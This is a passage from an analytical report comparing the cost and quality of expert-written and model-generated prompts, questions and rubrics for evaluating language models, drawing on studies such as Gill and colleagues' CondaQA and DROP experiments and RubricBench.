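- A quarter of the model's drafts are faulty, and an expert needs 30 minutes to repair one. Gill and colleagues found 27% of generated questions invalid for one of their datasets and 11% for the other.
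- Reviewers find every fault, and all the experts' prompts survive review.

| Who writes and checks the set | Expert hours | Cost | Faulty items left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts write it and review it | 1,500 | $225,000 | None |
| A model writes it, experts check everything | 625 | $93,850 | None |
| A model writes it, experts check one item in ten | 62.5 | $9,475 | About 225 |
| A model writes it, nobody checks | 0 | $100 | About 250 |

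A fully checked model-generated set costs 42% as much as a human-written one, and almost all of that money goes to the checkers. The percentage depends on how long checking takes compared with writing. It stays about the same whatever the experts earn, because a change in pay changes both totals by about the same proportion.

The large savings come from not checking the items, which leaves a worse test. If each fault causes a correct response to fail, a perfect model would score about 75% on the unchecked set. The buyer could check 100 items to estimate the fault rate to within about 8 or 9 percentage points, but would repair only about 25 of the 250 faulty items that way.

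The assumption that reviewers find every fault favours the model-generated set. A reviewer can easily see that a criterion is wrong, but noticing a missing one takes some of the same thought as writing the rubric. In the leisure-centre example, all five explicit criteria could be correct and the reviewer might still not think of the refund. Fifteen minutes may be too short to review a prompt and ten criteria and also notice what is missing.

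The total for the human-written set is also sensitive to the other assumptions:

| Change to the assumptions | Cost of the human-written set |
|---|---|
| Experts earn $50 an hour | $112,500 |
| Experts earn $300 an hour | $675,000 |
| Writing takes three hours instead of one | $525,000 |
| Only 42% of drafts survive | about $535,000 |
| A third expert reviews every item | $262,500 |

Three hours is plausible. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese news feature, describes Mercor contractors who spent hours on each task, writing a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed list of criteria. The 42% survival rate comes from Scale AI's private set. Some prompts written for AdvancedIF must also have gone unused, since the benchmark includes only those that a model failed. Discarding a model-written draft wastes only ten cents, unless a person has already checked it.

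### The costs that recur

The buyer has to replace the set when it stops being useful. If it lasts a year, the human-written version costs $225,000 a year. If it lasts six months, which Artificial Analysis says is typical for tests in its main index, that version costs $450,000 a year.

Shah and colleagues' clinician-written rubrics show how quickly expert work can become less useful. Over seven versions of the same note-writing product, the median score rose from 84% to 95%, and the top quarter of notes reached 100%, leaving less room to measure further improvement. Nearly all of the rise came at once, when the developers updated the underlying language models to better ones released by other companies.

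Each new model's responses also need marking. Marking one response to each of the 1,000 prompts requires 10,000 verdicts. At the pace of Qin and colleagues' experts, three people would spend a total of 213 hours on this, at a cost of about $32,000. Using a judge at the *JHealthBench-L* price would cost about $9. Human marking would therefore cost more than writing the test once the buyer had tested about seven models. For 19 models, the number on Scale AI's leaderboard, human marking would cost about $606,000, compared with $177 for the judge.

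Using one expert per verdict instead of three would cut the cost of human marking by two-thirds, but no one would correct that expert's mistakes. Even then, a model would save more money on marking than on any other step, which helps explain why benchmarks with human-written prompts and criteria, such as AdvancedIF, still use a model as the judge.

### Why so little of it is public

For university researchers, cost alone explains much of the scarcity. At $225 per prompt, the $2,000 that Gill and colleagues paid their participants would have bought about nine prompts. Qin and colleagues had people mark only a tenth of InFoBench's prompts because of the expense, and they say writing by hand limits how far they can expand the set. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* calls the cost of expert-written rubrics "prohibitive" and gives it as the reason researchers turned to automatic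 methods.

Large AI companies can easily afford such a set. Mercor claims on its website that it pays its experts about $2 million a day, according to Fortune. The experts' share of the $225,000 set would be $150,000, less than a tenth of one day's payments. The AI companies must publish so little mostly because they have other uses for the same expert hours.

People who write test data could instead write training data, which a developer can use to improve its product rather than only measure it. He et al. collected between 20,000 and 30,000 expert prompt-rubric pairs to train a model that writes rubrics, 12 to 18 times the 1,645 items in AdvancedIF. They also trained a judge on human verdicts on responses to about 19,000 prompts. Surge AI's ComplexConstraints has about 12 training prompts for every public test prompt.

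Publishing a test also makes it less valuable to the developer that paid for it. Competitors can use it for free and tune their models to it, which makes it less useful sooner. Economists would call this a public-good problem, because everyone benefits from a shared test but each company would rather someone else paid for it. A company can avoid helping its competitors by keeping its test private.

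Data suppliers have more reason to publish, because a respected benchmark advertises their work. They can publish a small benchmark for this purpose and sell the rest of their data. Outsiders also struggle to find out what such data costs. For example, the terms of *ClinConsensus*'s contracts with its suppliers are confidential, so its budget is only approximate.

Suppliers are also trying to reduce the expert time that each rubric needs. Handshake AI recruits experts, yet its researchers built a system that generates rubrics automatically, described in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026). They recommend using only as many criteria as necessary, partly because people may have to edit and review each one. They also want rubrics to remain useful for stronger future models, since an expert's review is worth paying for only if the rubric lasts.

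## Experiments comparing human and model-written test questions

Having a model write test questions saves effort only if the questions measure models about as well as human-written ones. In the most direct comparison, Gill and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from April 2024, write new versions of two reading tests. The generated questions mostly followed the original guidelines, but models usually scored higher on them than on the human-written questions. Two other studies found that generated tests can rank models in roughly the same order as human-written ones. None of the three studies covers instruction following, for which the evidence is more limited.

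### Generating and filtering the questions

CondaQA, one of the two tests, covers negation. Each question is about something that follows from a negated statement in a Wikipedia passage. For example, after reading that adult manatees lack premolars, a human writer asked whether a skull with premolars could belong to an adult manatee.

Each passage also comes in three edited versions. A paraphrase edit rewords the negation, a scope edit changes what the negation applies to, and an affirmative edit removes the negation. The original and its three edits form a bundle, which a model passes only if it answers the same question correctly for all four. This detects models whose answers depend on the presence of the word "not" rather than on what it implies.

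DROP tests reasoning about quantities, such as comparing the lengths of two touchdowns in a match report. Its compositional edits add a step to the question, and its temporal edits change the order of events in the passage.

Gill and colleagues first gave GPT-4-Turbo the original crowd workers' instructions. For CondaQA, one of the authors judged at most 4 of 16 questions to be valid, meaning that they met the original guidelines. The team then wrote new prompts that split the work into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to identify what the passage negated, reverse the negation, consider what the reversal implied, and only then write a question.

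Generating more questions than needed and filtering them improved validity on CondaQA the most. GPT-4-Turbo wrote eight questions per passage. Further model calls checked each one against a list of requirements, such as whether it concerned the negated statement, and the researchers kept the first question that passed every check. This raised the number of valid questions from 6 of 16 to 13 of 16. Adding examples of different types of reasoning to the prompt helped with DROP but reduced the number of valid CondaQA questions back to 6 of 16.

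The final prompts did less well on larger samples:

| Generated item | Number checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 114 | 72.8% |
| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 114 | 96.5% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 114 | 88.6% |
| CondaQA affirmative edits | 114 | 98.2% |
| DROP questions | 115 | 88.7% |
| DROP compositional edits | 100 | 65.0% |
| DROP temporal edits | 100 | 86.0% |

If faults within a bundle are independent, only 61% of CondaQA bundles (0.728 × 0.965 × 0.886 × 0.982) are entirely valid. A person has to find and discard the other 39%.

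### Which questions researchers preferred

The team paid 16 researchers to compare generated and human-written items, showing them each pair in random order. The researchers imagined that they were building the test and chose the item that better met its specification.

| Item | Generated better | Human better | Equally good | Equally bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondaQA questions | 35.5% | 32.3% | 16.1% | 16.1% |
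| CondaQA paraphrase edits | 32.3% | 19.3% | 35.5% | 12.9% |
| CondaQA scope edits | 38.7% | 35.5% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| DROP questions | 25.0% | 18.8% | 53.1% | 3.1% |
| DROP compositional edits | 18.8% | 34.4% | 43.8% | 3.1% |

(The table omits affirmative edits, because their published percentages add up to only 91%.)

Gill and colleagues conclude that the researchers generally preferred the generated edits, but the margins are small. Each comparison covers only 31 or 32 pairs. For CondaQA, the researchers preferred the generated question in 11 pairs and the human-written one in 10. For DROP, the counts were 8 and 6. A safer conclusion is that the researchers considered the two kinds about equally good.

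Counting only the generated questions that both the author and the researcher thought valid increases the lead to 8 to 3 for CondaQA questions. But this favours the model, because it removes the model's failures and keeps the human writers'.

Even a tie is surprising, since the human-written items came from two respected tests. Gill and colleagues' explanation is that the generated items were simpler and followed the guidelines closely, while the human writers interpreted the guidelines more loosely and sometimes added flair. The researchers judged 58% of the human-written CondaQA questions valid, compared with 65% of the generated ones.

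Model judges have shown a similar preference. In *CHIMERA* (2026), o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked mathematics and physics problems written by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro above human-written ones from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The same two companies made both the judges and the models that wrote the problems, which may have influenced the result. Neither comparison measured how hard the questions were to answer.

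### Which questions were harder

To measure difficulty, Gill and colleagues tested five models on the generated items and on human-written items for the same passages. They used only the generated items that one author judged valid and that at least two of the three paid online readers answered the same way, which left 44 complete CondaQA bundles and 50 DROP questions with a compositional edit.

| Model | CondaQA bundles, human | CondaQA bundles, generated | DROP questions, human | DROP questions, generated |
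|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 39.5 | 45.5 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2 | 47.7 | 61.7 | 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 41.9 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2 | 36.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5 | 38.6 | 57.9 | 75.8 |

The CondaQA columns show the percentage of bundles in which the model answered every question correctly. The DROP columns show token F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that appear in the correct answer and R is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's answer. A model that answers "Smith" when the correct answer is "Kevin Smith" scores 0.67, or 67 on the table's scale.

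All five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions. On CondaQA bundles, the three OpenAI models gained 6 to 11 points, Qwen barely changed, and Llama lost 15.

Some published examples suggest why the generated questions were easier. One CondaQA passage describes a southern pole star that is more than a degree from the pole and barely visible on a clear night. The human writer asked whether inexperienced sailors could easily use it to find their direction to within one degree on a cloudless night. To answer, a model must consider both the star's faintness and its position. GPT-4-Turbo asked whether navigators could rely on the star under cloudy skies or in light-polluted areas, which a model can nearly answer from common sense. A generated DROP question asked how many touchdowns a player scored, and the passage gives the answer by calling his last one "his second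 of the game".

Not every pair follows this pattern. For one passage, the human writer asked only for the length of the longest field goal, while the generated question required subtraction.

Faulty human-written questions could also lower scores, but they probably aren't the main reason. People answer 91.9% of the original CondaQA questions correctly and score 96.4 on DROP, so a careful reader can answer most of the human-written questions.

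The DROP gap probably overstates the difference, however. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on the human-written questions in this sample but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the full DROP test, close to its 84.8 on the generated set. The sample contains only questions for which earlier researchers had written compositional edits, and these questions seem unusually hard. Gill and colleagues ruled out a scoring error but did not find the cause. DROP's original writers also had to produce questions that an older model, BiDAF, could not answer, a requirement that did not apply to the generated questions.

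CondaQA doesn't have this problem, since o3-mini and Llama scored about the same on the small sample as on the full set. On the unedited passages alone, all five models scored higher on the generated questions, by about 7 points on average. That estimate is more believable than DROP's 20 points, though it comes from only about 60 questions.

The prompts may have contributed too. Gill and colleagues suggest that splitting the work into small steps, each with its own check, could have made the questions more valid but also easier. A filter that relies on a model may reject a difficult question because the model can't determine whether the question is valid.

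People who buy or build tests won't find this weakness through ordinary review. A reviewer who checks model-written questions against the guidelines will approve most of them and may prefer them to human-written ones. The weakness appears only when someone runs models on both sets.

### Did the ranking change?

On CondaQA bundles, Llama ranked first on the human-written set and last on the generated one. Of the ten pairs of models, three are ranked the same way on both sets, six are ranked the opposite way, and one is tied, so Kendall's tau is −0.3. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

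The data support this conclusion only weakly. The percentages imply 43 human-written bundles, of which Llama passed 22 and the other four models passed 16, 17, 17 and 18. With two more correct bundles, the lowest-scoring model would have tied the second-best. Llama's drop of 15 points has a margin of error of about 20 points.

Llama's reversal also depended on whether the passages in a bundle shared a conversation. In the main experiment, each model answered the question for all the passages in a bundle within one conversation. When the researchers used a separate conversation for each passage, Llama passed 27.9% of the human bundles and 27.3% of the generated ones, and tau for the five models rose to 0.5. For single DROP questions, the five models rank in the same order on both sets.

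### Questions generated from documents

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) reports a larger study of rankings. Majurski and Matuszek wanted a cheap way to test knowledge of a specialist field. Their program splits a document into sections, and a model lists the topics in each one. The same model then writes a question for each topic, with the correct answer and a justification. The models being tested do not see the document.

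They used passages from 12 existing datasets that already had human-written questions, sampling 100 passages from each. Thirteen models took turns as the question writer. For each generated test, the researchers compared the scores with those on the human-written questions in two ways. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models:

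ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / n(n² − 1)

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's positions in the two rankings. Like Kendall's tau, ρ ranges from −1 to 1, but ρ is usually larger for the same pair of rankings.

| Question writer | Pearson, multiple choice | Spearman, multiple choice | Pearson, open-ended | Spearman, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five models combined | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
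| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.42 |

The paper's headline figure of 0.91 is for multiple-choice questions from the five models combined. With 13 models ranked, it corresponds to a typical shift of between one and two places from the human ranking. The figure for open-ended questions is 0.61, which corresponds to a typical shift of more than three places. This is less encouraging for instruction following, where responses are nearly always open-ended.

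The choice of question writer matters a great deal, and more capable models do not always write better questions. GPT-4.1 mini wrote multiple-choice questions so easy that every model scored close to 100%. Majurski and Matuszek suspect that questions with too much detail help the tested model recall the answer. On CondaQA, however, the easy questions were short, so length alone does not indicate difficulty.

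In this comparison, Llama 4 Maverick reworked the human-written questions from 11 of the 12 datasets, rewording those that made sense only next to their passage and adding wrong answers for the multiple-choice version. Maverick also ranked first on both measures for generating multiple-choice questions, possibly because its wording appeared in both the human-written and model-written sets. However, the results changed little when two other models did the rewriting, which counts against this explanation.

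A second experiment avoids the rewriting problem. The researchers generated questions from free textbooks in six subjects and compared the results with the matching parts of MMLU-Pro, an established knowledge test. The Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the Spearman correlation 0.83, even though the two tests did not cover the same topics. The researchers checked 120 of the questions by hand and found that 111 were well formed and had the right answer.

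Majurski and Matuszek say their method is not yet suitable for the most capable models. It is better suited to choosing among smaller, cheaper ones.

### Rankings from model-written documents

*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) cites both studies and tests whether model rankings from generated material also hold for human-written material. The benchmark contains 62,899 short documents that 25 language models wrote on assigned subjects. It tests embedding models, which convert a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts end up close together. The main task is to sort documents into 21 subject classes from the Library of Congress.

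He ranked 24 embedding models on this task, then again on two human-written collections: passages from Project Gutenberg (a library of free books) and catalogue records from LCSHBench.

| Collections compared | Spearman correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written documents and Gutenberg passages | 0.870 | 0.61 to 0.98 |
| Model-written documents and catalogue records | 0.765 | 0.43 to 0.96 |
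| Gutenberg passages and catalogue records | 0.958 | 0.86 to 0.99 |

Comparing the two human-written collections shows how much agreement to expect when neither is model-generated. The generated documents agree less with each human collection than the human collections do with each other, but the intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance.

Bommarito also set a pass mark before running three more versions of the subject task. The rankings had to correlate at 0.6 or more, with an interval entirely above zero, in at least three of the four versions. All four versions passed against both human collections, but they reuse the same documents and labels, so they are not independent confirmations.

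The generated documents were much easier to classify than the Gutenberg passages or catalogue records, so the scores themselves did not carry over. A simple word-frequency classifier, trained and tested within each collection, had a macro-F1 score (an average over the 21 classes, with a maximum of 1) of 0.88 on the generated documents, 0.51 on the Gutenberg passages and 0.56 on the catalogue records.

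The generated documents are easier partly because they name their own subject more often. The name of the subject class appears in the first 200 words of 19% of them, compared with 6% of the Gutenberg passages. Deleting subject words and other label terms lowered the embedding models' average score by about 3 points and hardly changed their ranking, so these words account for only a small part of the difference in difficulty.

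### Why the rankings differ between studies

In all three studies, models generally scored higher on the model-written questions. The results differ mainly on ranking, which several differences between the studies could explain.

How reliably a test ranks models depends partly on how widely their abilities vary. Majurski and Matuszek ranked models from 3 billion parameters up to GPT-4.1, so even a rough test could separate the weakest from the strongest. But on the human CondaQA bundles, four of the five models had nearly the same score. If two models' true pass rates are 40% and 45%, a test with 44 bundles will put them in the wrong order about a third of the time. If the rates are 40% and 70%, this will happen less than once in 500 tests.

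Bommarito saw a similar effect when he compared rankings on two of his own tasks, sorting documents by subject and by genre. The correlation was 0.45 across the first nine models, all of them small, and 0.815 across all 24. A high correlation across a varied group of models is therefore weak evidence that a generated test can separate the top few, which is often what a buyer wants it to do.

Gill and colleagues also had less data, with 44 bundles from one dataset and a single question writer. The figure of 0.91 comes from scores averaged over 12 datasets, which reduces the effect of any one dataset's peculiarities. If Majurski and Matuszek had used only Llama 3.2 3B, they would have reported a correlation of 0.25 for multiple-choice questions and reached a much more negative conclusion.

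The tests also differ in whether the model under test sees the source text. Majurski and Matuszek give the document to the question writer but withhold it from the models under test, so the writer can produce a hard question just by asking about an obscure fact. In CondaQA and DROP, the models under test are given the passage, so the writer has to devise a question that requires reasoning. Grounding questions in documents may therefore help more in a test of knowledge than in a test of reading.

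### The evidence on instruction-following prompts

No published study appears to have compared models' scores on human-written and model-generated instruction-following prompts written to the same brief. He et al. report no such comparison for AdvancedIF.

The closest experiment is in *UNSPECIFIC* (Sharma, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), which studies a common way of generating prompts. A model reads an existing article and lists instructions that the article satisfies, and the model under test has to write a new article that follows them. Because the original article satisfies every instruction, at least one valid response is guaranteed to exist. Each prompt in the study had 39 instructions, all written by GPT-4.1 Mini.

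The researchers also paid crowd workers to write instructions for the same news-writing tasks, and asked two people with master's degrees in computer science which instructions seemed more natural. They preferred the crowd workers' instructions in 59% of the comparisons and the model's in 36%. The model's instructions tended to be too specific. For example, one was to begin by describing high-school students walking out of class across Alaska, and someone who already knew that much about the article would have little need for help writing it.

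They were also easy to follow. GPT-5 Mini met 90% of them, often by copying an instruction's wording into its article. Articles written without the instructions still met 20–30% of them.

Sharma and colleagues tried to fix both problems. To make the instructions more general, they had the model list only those that two similar articles both satisfied. They then had it replace any instruction that was already met by an article written from the basic task alone. GPT-5 Mini's score fell to 78%. The generated instructions were judged more natural in 48% of comparisons, and the crowd workers' instructions in 41%. With about 50 judgements per method, a 7-point lead could easily be chance, and the two judges agreed only 60% of the time. Still, the result suggests that a better procedure can make generated instructions harder without making them less natural.

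The procedure also affected how models compared. On blog posts, two small models, LFM2 24B and Gemma 3n E4B, followed 57% and 58% of the instructions drawn from single articles, but 70% and 56% of the instructions common to two articles.

The researchers did not test models on the crowd workers' instructions, so the study lacks the comparison that matters most here. It shows that one common method produces easy prompts, but not that people would have written harder ones.

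Generated prompts can also be hard when they are designed to expose weaknesses. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2026) describes an automated system that makes slightly altered versions of IFEval prompts, and reports that performance fell by up to 61.8%. The study uses its own measure of reliability, so this drop is not directly comparable with the accuracy differences above.

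*LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM* (2024) examined requests that users had sent to AI assistants and found that only 6.3% of the instructions in them belonged to any of IFEval's 25 types. Eleven of those types never appeared. IFEval's instructions come from a fixed list, so a model asked to imitate varied real requests might cover more of what users ask for.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026) used models to write complex single requests, starting from simple ones sent to a popular chat service. It did not use models to write conversations, citing the difficulty of simulating realistic user behaviour over several turns.

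### What should carry over to instruction following

The finding that valid items can be too easy should also apply to instruction-following tests, because Sharma and colleagues found the same problem in instructions. A developer who generates prompts should therefore test them on models as well as having people review them. One easy check is to see which instructions a model satisfies without being shown them. Developers should also not treat scores on generated and human-written prompts as interchangeable. The two kinds of prompts may rank a varied group of models similarly but still disagree about which models are best.

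The size of the difference is less likely to carry over. GPT-4-Turbo is an old model, and a newer one might write harder questions. Instruction-following prompts are also easier to make difficult, because the writer can add more instructions. A model will rarely follow every instruction in a long list, even if each one is easy, so all-or-nothing scores can be very low. But few users would type 39 instructions, so this kind of difficulty may have little to do with ordinary use.

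Grounding in documents probably also helps less with instruction-following prompts, which have to state most of their requirements, than with knowledge tests, which can withhold the answer. Instructions derived from a finished text also tend to describe what the text contains. It would be hard to infer from a finished email that the leisure-centre manager had an unstated wish not to promise refunds, since a good email wouldn't mention them.

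A direct experiment would need far more prompts than Gill and colleagues had questions. Researchers would need about 400 human-written and 400 model-written prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in one model's all-or-nothing score. At the $225 per prompt estimated earlier, the human-written prompts would cost about $90,000, which may be why nobody seems to have run one.

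## Experiments comparing human and model-written criteria

Researchers have compared human-written and model-written criteria more directly than they have compared prompts from the two sources. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had model judges choose the better of two responses and changed only the source of the rubric. Google's Gemini-3-Flash agreed with human preferences 58.0% of the time when it used rubrics it wrote itself and 85.3% of the time when it used human-written ones. Later methods have narrowed this gap, and one has almost closed it, but that method learned from more than 36,000 human preferences. The gap is also smaller for instruction following than for other kinds of request.

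### The same judge with different rubrics

RubricBench has 1,147 requests, each with two responses and a label showing which one people preferred. Zhang and colleagues took these pairs from existing collections, including HelpSteer3 and RewardBench 2, and kept only the difficult ones. A pair could qualify because the request was complex, or because the worse response was better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long as the better one. It could also qualify if judge models made two or more reasoning errors when comparing the responses.

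Nine experts wrote the rubrics. For each request, two of them independently drafted criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only the criteria both experts agreed on. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Seven models then judged pairs of responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written from the request alone, and with the human-written rubric. The table shows how often each model chose the response that people preferred.

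| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human-written rubrics than with rubrics they wrote themselves, and the more capable judges gained about as much as the weaker ones. The judges' own rubrics also helped, but by only 2 to 7 points for most models. Guessing would score 50%.

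Model-generated checklists can be much worse than human-written ones and still be better than no checklist. Cook and colleagues had reported in 2024 that generated checklists improve both evaluation and generation by language models. In their method, TICK, a model turns a request into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. When Zhang and colleagues tried TICK on RubricBench, it raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 40.2% to 45.2% and DeepSeek's from 38.8% to 50.4%.

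Model-written rubrics are part of the problem, along with how badly models apply rubrics. Two people judged 100 of the pairs and chose the preferred response 92% of the time with the human rubrics, but only 61% with Gemini's rubrics. Gemini's own accuracy on these pairs fell from 83% to 54%. The two people did not judge any pairs without a rubric, so it is unclear whether Gemini's rubrics made their judgments worse or simply did not help.

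### A smaller gap for instruction following

The gap depends heavily on the kind of request. The next table gives Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy when it used OpenRubric, a method of prompting a model for criteria.

| Type of request | Generated rubric | Human rubric | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 |
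| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 |

With DeepSeek as the judge, the gap for instruction following was 8 points, probably because these requests state most of their requirements, so a model can write many of the criteria by restating the request. In the safety pairs, the right response is often a refusal, which the request never mentions. In one pair, the request is for a detailed description of a real celebrity's headless body. The generated rubric checked whether the response supplied the details, while the human-written one checked whether it declined.

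The estimate for instruction following is rough, however. Zhang and colleagues put these pairs at 8.8% of the benchmark, although *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, 2026) counts 123, nearly 11%. With so few pairs, the 11-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points. Some of the pairs also test simple instructions that code can check, such as a request for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. These pairs are weak evidence about the harder parts of advanced instruction following, such as limits carried over from earlier turns or a conflict with a system prompt.

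### Missing criteria and unmatched criteria

To find out what was wrong with the generated rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the human ones criterion by criterion. A Qwen model decided whether two criteria matched, which required them to accept and reject essentially the same responses. The researchers then calculated two figures:

Rubric recall = human criteria that a generated criterion matches / all human criteria

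Hallucination rate = generated criteria that match no human criterion / all generated criteria

For example, suppose a model writes eight criteria for the leisure-centre email, and four of them match criteria 1 to 4 in the human rubric. Its recall is 4/6, or 67%, and its hallucination rate is 4/8, or 50%.

| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
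| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |

CheckEval had the highest recall, possibly because it starts from general criteria that people chose. Even so, it missed nearly half of the human criteria.

"Hallucination" is a misleading name because an unmatched criterion can be sensible. In the manager's prompt, the pool is closing so that the heating can be replaced, but none of the six human criteria requires the email to include this reason. A model that added such a criterion would improve the rubric, but its hallucination rate would rise.

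Zhang and colleagues' data suggest that this happens often. They had another model rate how necessary each criterion was, from 1 (irrelevant or invented) to 5 (essential). It gave the lowest rating to 17.9% of the model-written criteria and 10.1% of the human ones. The model-written criteria were worse, but far fewer were rated irrelevant or invented than hallucination rates of 54–76% imply. More worryingly, 13.7% of the model-written criteria were both strict and unnecessary, compared with 8.4% of the human ones. At that rate, a 15-criterion rubric written by a model would contain about two such criteria.

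In the paper's best-known example, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to the format used by MongoDB, another database system, and wants it to "handle all the cases". No program of reasonable size could do so. The human-written rubric requires the response to admit this, say which queries it supports and write code for those. The generated rubric lacks this criterion. It instead requires the code to handle every case and to use particular software libraries that the user never mentioned, so it favours a response that falsely claims to be complete over one that explains the limits.

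Zhang and colleagues later use the request from this example to illustrate a judge's mistake, faulting the judge for choosing a response that leaves the conversion logic as comments. If both examples use the same pair of responses, they contradict each other about which response is better.

In another case, a user types "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings" without giving an interest rate. The human-written rubric requires the response to ask for the rate. The model-generated rubric checks the arithmetic, so a response that assumes 3% is rewarded. Both examples resemble criterion 6 in the leisure-centre rubric, because the decisive requirement is not in the request and has to be worked out by considering the user's position.

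### Why more sampling did not help

Zhang and colleagues sampled more rubrics, since a model that misses a criterion once might find it on another attempt. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, while Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at about 57%. Asking the models to revise their rubrics also made almost no difference. If a model reads "all the cases" literally every time, more samples will mostly repeat that mistake.

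Adding human criteria did raise Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy, from 75.4% with two criteria chosen at random to 85.3% with eight. Even two human criteria worked much better than a full generated rubric, although a typical OpenRubric rubric includes about half of the human criteria. These may be the obvious ones, which both responses meet, or the rubric's extra criteria may outweigh them. Adding one or two expert criteria to a rubric may help more than generating another dozen.

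Judges still made mistakes when given human-written rubrics. Sometimes a judge correctly identified that a response failed an essential criterion but chose it anyway. In one coding case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The judge identified that response B lacked one but picked it for its better explanation. In another case, the user asked for a screenplay about a real American football quarterback. Neither response was both a screenplay and about a real quarterback, and the judge chose the one that met more criteria overall, although its quarterback was fictional. When both responses met every criterion, judges made up another reason to prefer one.

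A judge can also misapply a criterion that a program could check. For the college request, Liu and Wang compared two systems that had written the same rule about the letter p. One judge ran a short program, found 16 in response A and 13 in response B, and chose A. The other judge only read the responses and chose B every time.

### Human rubrics as yardstick and contestant

The recall and hallucination figures score each rubric against the human rubric, which is also one of the rubrics being compared. The human rubric therefore scores perfectly by definition, and a generated rubric loses points wherever it differs, even where it is better. The accuracy figures are less affected because people chose the preferred responses separately from the rubrics.

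Matching the human rubric more closely does not always make a judge more accurate. Liu and Wang trained a small model to write rubrics, then trained it further by rewarding rubrics that led a judge to the preferred response. After the further training, the rubrics' agreement with the expert criteria on RubricBench's instruction-following requests fell from 46.3 to 38.1 F1, which combines recall with the share of generated criteria that match. The judge's accuracy hardly changed, rising from 61.0% to 62.1%.

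Agreement with experts still matters for an instruction-following test. Vaguer criteria about qualities like accuracy replaced some explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Losing that requirement doesn't affect a judge's choice between two responses that are both in Spanish, but a response in English can get full marks on a test that omits it.

A superfluous criterion does more damage in an all-or-nothing test than in RubricBench. If the SQL rubric requires a particular library and neither response uses it, the judge in RubricBench can still choose the better response, but under all-or-nothing scoring every response without that library scores zero. A gap measured on pairs of responses therefore can't be converted into an error in a benchmark score.

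The comparison also favours people because more work went into the human rubrics. Two experts and a reviewer contributed to each one, and the team tested whether some of them separated good responses from bad ones. Most generated rubrics are closer to a first draft. Human rubrics written quickly by one person would probably have done less well.

The selection of pairs matters even more. Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs that mislead models, and without a rubric DeepSeek did worse than guessing on them. On easier pairs, any rubric has much less room to help. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B on three general collections of response pairs. It averaged 87.0% with no rubric and 78.5% with its own rubrics. These results support the view that generated rubrics are often poor, but they also show that human rubrics could not have a 27-point advantage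 on such pairs.

### Learning criteria from human preferences

Sun and colleagues have come closest to matching the performance of human rubrics. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, their method scores 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for the judge's own rubrics.

They argue that models usually describe what makes a response good in general, whereas a useful criterion has to separate two responses that are close in quality. Their method therefore learns criteria from pairs in which people preferred one response:

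1. A model sees a request and both responses, with the preferred one marked, and writes two to six criteria that the preferred response meets better. These go into a shared bank.
2. A judge compares the two responses on each criterion. It adds or subtracts 1 if only one response passes, and 0.25 according to which response is better on that criterion.
3. A small neural network learns from the wording of requests which criteria to use, while each criterion also gets a fixed weight for its general importance.
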